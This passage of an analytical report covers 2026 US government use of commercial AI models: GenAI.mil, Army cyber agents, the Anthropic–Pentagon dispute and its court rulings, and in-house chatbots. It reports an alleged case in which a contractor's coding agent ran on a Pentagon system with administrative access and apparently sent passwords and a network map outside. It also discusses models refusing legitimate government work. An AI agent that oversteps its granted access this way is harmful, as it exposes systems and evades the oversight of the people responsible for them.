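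The May agreements also address the risk that a company might withdraw its model, which is one of the better reasons for a state to want its own. Responding to the dispute with Anthropic, Michael told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and that the department had sought "diversity of supply". If several suppliers have comparable models on the same classified network, the government can lose one with little disruption, and it gets much of the security of owning a model without having to build one. This approach fails if all the suppliers object to the same use, or if one model becomes much better than the rest.

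### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the department's portal for commercial AI on unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and the department intended it for all its roughly three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote to the workforce that he expected every member "to log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately" (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*).

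Use of GenAI.mil grew quickly. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported more than one million users after two months, and the department counted more than 1.3 million by the start of May. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) reported 1.5 million in June, and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million at the beginning of July. That is more than half of the people the department built the portal for.

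These totals appear to include anyone who has ever used it, and the activity figures are more modest. In the first five months, users sent "tens of millions" of prompts. If that means between 20 and 90 million, the average user sent between 3 and 14 prompts a month, which is light use. Users also deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents", but the department did not explain what the agents could do. An agent that reformats a memo and one that changes entries in a supply database would each count as one. Warren complained that the department was citing the amount of use as its evidence of success.

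*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials said in December that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Gemini on the portal, but ChatGPT and Grok arrived only on August 31, 2026, and Claude was not added because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The delay for ChatGPT shows how long an accredited deployment can take after an agreement. The department announced its partnership with OpenAI in February, when work began on a version for controlled unclassified information. According to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), an OpenAI official expected in June that this version would be ready in early July, but it took almost two months longer.

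All three models have approval for Impact Level 5. The Department of War says ChatGPT Mil, the military version, is for "document-heavy unclassified work" such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. Fortune (2026) reports that it keeps data within its own environment and that the data is not used to train OpenAI's models. Staff can upload files for it to read and group them into projects. This is still mostly the first level of access, because an employee chooses each document and the model cannot search for others.

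Systems with low access can still do consequential work. Hale describes Pentagon officials boasting that they used the portal to write reports to Congress. A model that only drafts can therefore influence what legislators read about the department they oversee, although an official still signs the report. Some of the work may also become hard to move to another company's product. Grok's version lets units save "reusable playbooks" that capture institutional knowledge. The department says it is building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock", but a unit that has spent two years writing playbooks for one product will have a reason to stay with it unless the playbooks also work in others.

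For now, officials treat the models as interchangeable tools with different strengths. One official told Nextgov that they liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text, and wanted people to be able to choose between them.

Some tools do more than chat. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an agent, developed with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. The figure comes from Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the team that built the agent and so is not a neutral source. His team builds on several platforms, including GenAI.mil and Maven. The Army also has a chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, that uses only approved guidance to tell recruiters which waiver an applicant needs.

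The same report raises a problem with the second level of access. Garrett Lee, of the technology company Broadcom, imagines a model that can read maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment readiness and deployment plans. Each dataset is properly protected, but when someone asks which units are most likely to be in trouble over the next 60 days, the model combines them into a list of military weaknesses that appears in none of them. An official who approves access to each dataset separately may therefore be giving the model, and everyone who can question it, information more sensitive than any one dataset contains.

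### Agents on military networks

The best official evidence of AI at the third level comes from Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's part of the military network. In April 2026 it created Task Force Lexington to develop AI agents for jobs such as data engineering and analyzing weaknesses in enemy systems. The agents trained in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before the command let them work on the live network, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. By October the command had planned an entire cyber protection team of agents.

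Army Cyber Command's commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that it was using AI agents to operate, defend and attack networks, and that "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop", as MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports. The command monitors each agent's performance and decides, task by task, what the agent may do alone. Eubank has asked how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time", so he expects the human checks to shrink. The agents probably rely on commercial models, given the department's policy of buying commercial AI first, though he did not say whose.

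Companies are involved in Project Griffin, the Army's plan for agents that detect and respond to cyberattacks before a human operator can get to a keyboard. The Army received 108 industry submissions, narrowed the field to ten companies and planned to make awards to two in October. It has yet to settle which responses an agent may make, and Eubank said the open question is whether "we as humans" are ready to let it act. An agent that disconnects a compromised computer without asking anyone would be making a small but binding decision. Cyber defense is a likely place for privately built AI to reach the highest level of access, because an attack can be over before an official has read the warning.

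An AI can also reach the third level without official approval. In October 2026 WIRED reported that a contractor for the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to a Pentagon system. Several intelligence agencies used the system, which was on the unclassified network NIPRNet. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) summarizes the allegations. The agent reportedly ran there for about two months with the contractor's administrative access and could write and deploy software and create cloud servers. It appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says that an independent investigation found the allegations without merit, and the Pentagon would not comment on the status of the systems.

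If the report is accurate, a commercial model had more power over that system than the department had officially given ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. As in the DOGE example, the model inherited the permissions of a person who already had an account. Commercial models may therefore have more access than formal approvals indicate.

### Civilian agencies and other democracies

The military contracts were partly a way to bring AI into the rest of the government. CDAO said in July 2025 that it was working with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to bring the best AI to the whole federal government and combine its buying power. The Anthropic dispute also extended beyond the Pentagon when the administration directed federal agencies generally to stop using the company's tools.

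In a project that spanned military and civilian government, Hetrick's team worked with staff from the military, the FBI and the Coast Guard to build an agent that prepares incident reports for the White House task force on the 2026 World Cup. He said the reporting process used to take about 20 minutes and now takes 90 seconds. Officials use the reports to coordinate their response, so nothing in his account puts the agent above the lower levels of access.

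Other democracies have also turned to American companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's July 2026 statement of its national security principles lists cyber defense partnerships with allies including Japan, South Korea and Germany, and with the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The list shows only that agreements exist, since such partnerships could involve anything from sharing warnings about attackers to using a model to scan government networks. Still, most governments cannot choose between a leading model of their own and one from a domestic company. Their alternative to a private developer, which may be foreign, is usually a weaker model.

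### The highest level, and what secrecy hides

There is much less public evidence that privately built language models make binding decisions or direct force. The reports about Iran describe help with targets but do not establish that a model chose a target and ordered the strike. OpenAI says its contracts forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or make "high-stakes automated decisions", but The Intercept interprets the deal as permitting whatever the government considers legal.

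Warren notes in her letter that no American law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The main restraint she cites is the department's own directive that such weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". She asks how the department decides what is appropriate and whether it plans to change the directive.

Weapons can reach this level with far simpler software. According to The Intercept, The New York Times in August 2026 described fully autonomous drones guided by machine learning software running on Nvidia chips. Such software can direct force without having general abilities such as drafting a letter. As far as the public can tell, the most capable general-purpose models still mostly advise the people who make decisions.

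The public can see only part of this access, because disclosure rules leave out much of the work. The 2025 awards were Other Transaction Agreements, which are flexible contracts that fall outside the normal federal purchasing rules. The journalist Poulson explains that these agreements are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending site. He found an OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command that had gone unnoticed at least partly for this reason. The administration has also begun to end anonymous access to the older procurement database that had revealed more than $100 billion in military AI contracts.

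Company secrecy adds to official secrecy. The Brennan Center for Justice argues that because many military AI systems are proprietary, the Pentagon itself may lack the data it needs to check how they perform. A developer's own employees can also be unaware of how its systems are used. In April 2026, hundreds of Google workers urged their chief executive to refuse classified work, partly because harmful uses could occur without the workers' knowledge.

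Secrecy hides a model's data and permissions, as well as how often officials reject its proposals. Warren asked the department whether it uses AI at any stage of choosing targets, and whether AI analyzes bulk data about Americans. Without answers, outsiders cannot tell whether a classified model summarizes reports or makes recommendations that officers approve without reading. The lack of public cases at the highest level is therefore only weak evidence that there are none.

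The record is clearer about the lower levels of access. Privately developed models already run on classified networks and read intelligence data. Where agents have begun to act on military networks, the Army's stated concern is how they behave, not who made them. A state-built model could not gain much advantage at these levels, because companies' models already have this access. If state control does give a model access that companies' models can't get, that access is most likely to involve binding decisions and the use of force, where a supplier's terms and its freedom to withdraw matter most.

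## Can a company limit the state's use of its AI, and can the state override it?

A company can write limits into its contracts and train its model to refuse some tasks, but in 2026 the US government showed that it can severely penalize a company that insists on such limits. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best test so far of whether a supplier's terms give a state reason to want its own AI. Anthropic kept two limits on Claude, the government excluded the company from defense work, and two federal courts disagreed about whether the exclusion was lawful.

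### The two limits

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the policy for ordinary customers and allowed the military to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision.

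Claude was still used for sensitive work under these limits. While they were in force, a Pentagon agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the department recorded no concern about the company as a supplier before March 2026.

In fall 2025 the department and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Under such any-lawful-use terms, the law is the only limit on what the government does with a model. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put these terms into any contract through which the department buys AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

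Amodei defended the limits on different grounds. He told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Suppose an agency with a small staff lawfully holds ten million messages. If only people can read them, most will stay private because the staff can't get through them all, whatever the law permits. A model that reads them all in a day removes that protection without any change in the law.

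As models improve, the argument from reliability gets weaker, and a good enough test result could settle it, but the argument about surveillance gets stronger. The Pentagon therefore could not expect Anthropic to drop its limit on surveillance once Claude got better.

### The deadline and the directive

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

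The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defense orders, and it is the law behind the DX rating. Lin observed that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. The threats make more sense as bargaining, because Anthropic could not keep both its terms and its customer under either one.

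Hegseth never carried out the threat to compel Anthropic, so no court has ruled on whether the act allows it. An order to deliver Claude without the usage policy would have immediately removed the two written limits, but it would not have changed what Anthropic had trained the model to refuse. To change that, the government would have had to order engineers to retrain Claude against their employer's wishes, and it would have had trouble telling whether they had done it well.

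Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump posted a directive telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though departments such as the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, that barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customer emails. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized this ban.

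The formal findings came afterward. Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On March 5 the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Civilian agencies moved much faster than that. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's post. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to use it the next day, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon, where Claude was more deeply integrated, kept using it in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). An executive can therefore cut off a company's model in days where officials use it lightly, but needs months where operations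 depend on it.

### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company had to challenge the two designations in different courts. One statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives an excluded supplier 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026). Anthropic challenged the other designation, along with Trump's directive and Hegseth's boycott, before Lin in San Francisco.

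| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by Congress | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Lin's district court | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2 to 1, September 25, 2026 |

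The opposite results rest partly on this difference in wording. One court can hold that an American company arguing openly about a contract is not an adversary intent on subversion, while another can hold that the same company is a person who manipulates a product.

### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin had suspended the government's measures on March 26 with a preliminary injunction. In her final ruling, she read section 3252 as a law against covert acts, such as hidden malicious code. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and a supplier does not become an adversary by asking hard questions or being stubborn about a contract.

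The government's factual case also narrowed during the litigation. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic produced sworn evidence that it had no access to deployed models. The government did not rebut this evidence, and then argued that the company might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin replied that any software vendor could do that, so the only thing that set Anthropic apart was the department's distrust.

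Lin also found procedural failures. The statute requires the secretary to decide that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth asserted that none were available but discussed no alternatives. The department's rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead. On March 4, two days after the date on the assessment, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin took this as evidence that the security rationale was a pretext.

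She also held that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, and by denying it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She relied partly on the timing of the sanctions, which came one day after Amodei's public statement. The timing is weaker evidence than she suggests, because Hegseth had set the February 27 deadline before Amodei published anything about the meeting. The officials' words are stronger evidence. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo listed the company's hostility in the press among the reasons its risk level had risen.

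Lin described the Pentagon as free to choose its AI vendor, and the relief she granted let it stop buying Claude if it ended its contracts lawfully. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

The appeals court had shown its leanings in April, when it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military technology during a war. In the same order, the court traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

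In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The decision depended on the meaning of the word "manipulate". Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he held that the company's motive doesn't matter because the law concerns what a supplier does to a product's function.

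The majority then considered whether the Pentagon had reason to worry, noting that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Katsas concluded that if a company was willing and able to enforce its contract through training, a defense system might "fail to engage" when needed, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports.

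The two courts contradict each other on the constitutional claims. The majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on AI policy. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion. The courts may have differed partly because Lin was also judging Trump's directive and the boycott, which were much broader than an exclusion from defense systems and harder to explain as a response to a contract term.

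Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress passed the 2018 act to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security.

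Her objection is serious because all the leading developers train their models to decline some requests. If such training is manipulation, they all fit that part of the definition, and the secretary chooses which to exclude. He must still find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available, but the majority required little proof of either. Anthropic says in its petition for rehearing that the judges treated procedural shortfalls as harmless because a fuller process would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

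The majority's argument about the risk itself is stronger. A military that relies on a model needs to know when it will refuse, and the company's good intentions do not help an officer whose system stops responding. But the evidence that Claude Gov would do this is weak. The refusals that government lawyers repeatedly cited to Lin happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, where staff were using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. On the military operation, Lin found only that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude in conversation with a software vendor. Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop it, and Amodei told the department he had no objection.

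### Since the September ruling

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A think tank aligned with Trump opposed the request, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026). The government filed its opposition on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

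The full court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee that Anthropic wins.

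Until then, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and lets defense contractors use Claude for other customers. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create risk for everyone involved.

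Anthropic has survived the exclusion. It had told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers had written to it with concerns. Yet on November 19 it went public in one of the largest share sales in history, according to the Romanian daily Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Anthropic has enough civilian revenue to afford to turn down the Pentagon, but a firm that lives on defense contracts usually doesn't, so the threat of exclusion will put the most pressure on the suppliers that the military depends on most.

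### What OpenAI, Google and the others accepted

OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon covering classified networks within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. OpenAI says its contracts rule out some of the same uses, including directing autonomous weapons. But Amodei, whose rival company had just lost the Pentagon's business, told his staff in a memo that The Information published that the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the department was "safety theater". Outsiders cannot check his judgment against the contract because the government has withheld the contract's section on oversight.

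The wording matters because a limit that merely restates the law adds nothing to it. Suppose a contract forbids "unlawful surveillance" and the Justice Department then decides that a new program for mass surveillance of Americans is lawful. The contract would then permit the program, while a contract that forbids mass surveillance of Americans, lawful or not, would still prohibit it. Anthropic wanted a limit that would still apply if the government changed its legal opinion, and the any-lawful-use policy was meant to exclude such limits.

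Even less is public about Google, xAI and the other firms on the classified networks. Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 that other vendors had never raised the same concerns. Under his January order, the firms' later contracts should contain the any-lawful-use clause, unless officials granted unannounced exceptions.

Even with such a clause, a government may find that the model refuses its requests. The Pentagon appears to have recognized this, which would explain the request for "minimal refusal rates" in a version of OpenAI's contract. The Intercept found the phrase in version P00003, which it obtained after requesting only final, signed contracts. A separate document shows that the Pentagon and OpenAI agreed to the contents of an expanded P00003 on February 6, three weeks before the break with Anthropic.

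A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. It remains unclear which version became final, but OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase and the company rejected it. The Pentagon therefore asked for a model that would rarely refuse its requests, in addition to contractual permission to use it.

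Such a request can have an innocent purpose. A commercial model that refuses to discuss explosives is of little use to a bomb disposal unit, and the CDC's trouble with Claude shows that ordinary safeguards can obstruct legitimate government work. But an overall refusal rate counts refusing to answer a bomb technician's question the same as refusing an order that a soldier would have a duty to disobey.

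The other companies' agreements also affect whether a state needs its own AI. The Pentagon could avoid bargaining over terms by using a state laboratory, but it also avoids this when a company signs the any-lawful-use clause. In 2026, the access Anthropic lost went to more accommodating private suppliers.

### What each side can do

The company acts mostly before a model reaches the military, and the state acts mostly through its power to buy and to exclude.

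| Means | Who can use it | What it does | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Company | Forbid a use | The company can't see what happens on a classified network |
| Trained refusals | Company | Make the model decline a task wherever it runs | The department can test the model and reject it |
| New models | Company | Change how the next version behaves | The department decides whether to install it |
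| Withdrawal | Company | Ends support and future versions | Installed copies keep running |
| Procurement | State | Sets terms, or moves the work to a rival | The rival must be good enough |
| Exclusion | State | Bars the product from contractors' defense work too | Statutes and courts |
| Compulsion | State | Orders the company to supply the product | Courts have not tested it on a model's terms of use |

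Lin's order gives the most detailed public account of who controls a model after delivery. Anthropic hands Claude Gov to the department or its main contractor. Cloud providers and the department then test it by giving it prompts that resemble real work and comparing its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, and it has no access to the model once it is in place. Claude Gov has a monitoring feature that scores prompts for risk, but the feature can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

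Anthropic can't patch an installed model the way a software firm patches a program. It has to train a new one, which the department tests before deciding whether to replace the old one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the D.C. Circuit judges gave weight to the possibility that the company could push updates. If Lin's description is right, Anthropic can't install an update without the department's approval.

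The department's control is also incomplete. According to Lin, it tests and approves models, but Anthropic trains them. Testers can measure how often a model refuses the prompts they try, but they can't be sure how it will respond to an order nobody anticipated. The government called this the "black box" problem and conceded that Claude was no worse in this respect than other models. Officials can limit a model's permissions or take it out of service, but they can't tell from its weights which orders it will refuse.

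This helps explain why the two courts disagreed about whether Anthropic could enforce its limits. Lin found that the company had no technical way to enforce its usage policy on military work, which is true after delivery. Katsas found that it could enforce the policy through training, which it could do before delivery. Neither finding shows that Anthropic had trained Claude Gov to refuse the two prohibited uses.

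### Is a company's refusal a private veto?

Trump and Hegseth objected mainly to the idea of a company telling the military what to do. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can investigate a defense secretary or cut his budget, whereas nobody elected Amodei. Katsas made the point in constitutional terms, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

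Michael testified that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander facing incoming missiles should not have to wait for a company executive to answer the phone. If a dozen suppliers each had their own exceptions, officers would need lawyers on hand to know which system they could use. Lin described Anthropic as having offered a way to relax its limits, but an exception that requires the company's consent during a battle does resemble a veto.

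Anthropic replies that it never claimed authority over operations and that the Pentagon could always have bought from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Hegseth's own remark about his many other vendors supports Anthropic's position, since a replaceable supplier doesn't hold a veto. The complaint would be much stronger if one company had the only model capable of a vital task. Hegseth's reference to Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and the months the military needed to replace it suggest that Anthropic was hard to replace in early 2026, though not irreplaceable.

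The extent of the company's limits is also disputed. On CNBC on November 20, Michael said that Anthropic refuses to let the military use its software for battlefield management or weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker. Those restrictions go beyond the two in the court record. He may have meant the commercial terms that apply to defense contractors, but he did not say so. If he is right, the company's claim that it is asking for narrow exceptions looks weaker.

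The argument for letting a company keep such limits starts from the fact that a lawful use may still be unsafe to permit. The executive branch is the first to judge whether its own program is lawful, and it often does so in secret. Courts may take years to correct a wrong judgment, as the DOGE cases showed, and they can't review a program they don't know about. If a supplier refuses to take part, the government has to find another, which takes time and may expose the plan. The range of people who supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit suggests that this concern extends beyond AI companies. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities.

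Defenders of the government can reply that Congress should update old surveillance law for new technology, because legislators answer to the people under surveillance. A company's limits last only as long as its leaders want them. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions during the negotiations, and it now has public shareholders. And if a company may set any limit it likes, it could refuse to help with an antitrust investigation of itself as well as with mass surveillance.

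The reply about Congress is right in principle, but relying on Congress offers no protection while it fails to act. Competition and ordinary procurement answer the objection about bad limits better than a finding that the supplier threatens national security. If a company's terms are foolish or selfish, the Pentagon can decline them and buy elsewhere. Lin and the D.C. Circuit differed over whether the Pentagon may also punish the company or keep its products out of other firms' defense work.

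A single company's refusal is therefore a weak check while the state has other good suppliers. The government needs the agreement of Anthropic's leaders only until another firm's model is ready to do the same job. The check would be much stronger if all the leading developers kept the same limits, but Hegseth's January order requires each of them to give up such limits as a condition of doing business with the government.

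## How have AI systems built or directed by states fared?

When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in February 2026, it turned to other companies rather than to its own AI. The military services had been running their own chatbots since 2024, but the Air Force had shut down the most widely used one eight weeks before the break.

These in-house systems are the closest American test of whether officials give the state's own AI easier access. They test only part of that claim, because the agencies wrote and ran the applications but took the models inside them from private developers. They can still show whether officials are more willing to give access to a system that other officials run.

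### NIPRGPT

The Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, a chatbot for the military's unclassified network, in June 2024. It grew out of Dark Saber, a software platform on which service members write their own tools, according to the laboratory's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT*. NIPRGPT's lead developer, Collen Roller, described his team as "literally three guys" who had built about 12 web applications, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *How Federal Agencies Are Building Secure, Mission-Ready GPTs*.

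The laboratory began by running open-source models, which it had not trained, on its own servers. The Air Force never disclosed which models it used later, but they reportedly included customized versions of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. More than 80,000 people tried the chatbot within three months, and 700,000 across the Pentagon had used it by the time it shut down.

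NIPRGPT was a government system on a government network, but it stayed at the lowest level of access. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) said it could not reach any system outside its authorized boundary and put it at Impact Level 5, the same level as the commercial models now on GenAI.mil. Users could upload documents, and the software searched them for passages to give the model along with the user's question. Users could not upload classified or export-controlled material, health records, or anything that identified a person, so a personnel officer couldn't ask it to sort a list of names.

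The Air Force's authority over NIPRGPT did not extend to the Army's networks, and the Army blocked the system there on April 17, 2025. Gabriel Chiulli, the Army technology official who made the decision, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he was worried about how soldiers were using Army data, about conflicting guidance from two services, and about keeping records that the public could later request. Defense Department policy encourages parts of the department to accept each other's authority to operate but doesn't require it. A former Air Force adviser called the block legal but "a little bit out of the ordinary".

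Chiulli's other big concern was cost, because NIPRGPT was free to users and he didn't know when the Air Force would stop paying for it. Weeks after blocking NIPRGPT, the Army opened a workspace run by Ask Sage, which gives users a choice of commercial models and charges by the amount of text processed. Ask Sage was authorized for secret and top secret material, so the Army replaced another service's system with a company's product that had more access.

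The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025, and the Air Force told users of its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, that it would close on December 31, months ahead of schedule. Users had three weeks to move their work. The Air Force gave them no export tool, and their uploaded files would not transfer automatically, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. Outside firms had helped build the system, and its closure coincided with the end of a contract. Claude's users at the Pentagon later got six months to phase it out, far longer than NIPRGPT's users had.

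### CamoGPT

The Army's AI Integration Center began work on the Army's own chatbot, CamoGPT, in the fall of 2023 and first deployed it the following spring. By October 2024, CamoGPT was available on both the unclassified network and the secret network, SIPRNet, while NIPRGPT was available only on the unclassified network, according to the Marine Corps' *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities* (2024). A small Army team therefore put a language model on a secret network at about the same time as Anthropic, a leading developer, made Claude available on the secret-level platform of Palantir, an established defense contractor.

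It could do so because others had done the hardest work, training the models. "Our team does not train LLMs", the data engineer Aidan Doyle told Comanse (2025), in *Army Intelligence*. His team of three soldiers and five contractors hosted open models, whose weights anyone may download, from Meta, Google and Mistral. At one point CamoGPT ran Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which a member of the center called "expendable" if something better came out, according to *The US Army Is Using ‘CamoGPT’ to Purge DEI From Training Materials*. Running an open model on its own server gives the Army most of the control it would want from a model the state built. Meta can't see the prompts, withdraw the copy or veto a use, though the Army has no say in what Meta trains next.

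CamoGPT grew from about 10,000 users, an early figure reported by TechTarget, to 75,000 by August 2025. Doyle's team then hoped to make it a permanent program with a language model trained for the Army's acronyms and doctrine. But in January 2026 the Army said that CamoGPT had returned to research and development after the launch of the Ask Sage workspace, which by then offered more than 23 commercial models, as DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* (2026) reported. CamoGPT is now used to test AI agents.

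A third military system, CENTGPT, reused NIPRGPT's code on the classified networks of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Schuyler Moore, then the command's chief technology officer, said its summaries were less useful than she had hoped, according to GovCIO Media & Research. It was better at writing code and at flagging documents that the command could share, though people decided the doubtful cases. She described classified networks before such tools as "a barren wasteland". The command's only alternative at that point was to have no chatbot, which made it much easier for an in-house system to compare well.

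### DHSChat

The best American evidence that officials trust an in-house system with more data comes from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* (Boyce, 2024) explains that from 2023 the department let employees use commercial tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, but only with publicly available information. In December 2024 it opened DHSChat, which it ran itself, for use with internal information to about 19,000 headquarters staff and to pilot users in ten of its agencies. The department gave DHSChat much wider access to data even though, according to Government Executive's *DHS launches internal GenAI chatbot to leverage non-public data* (2024), it had the same underlying capabilities as the commercial tools.

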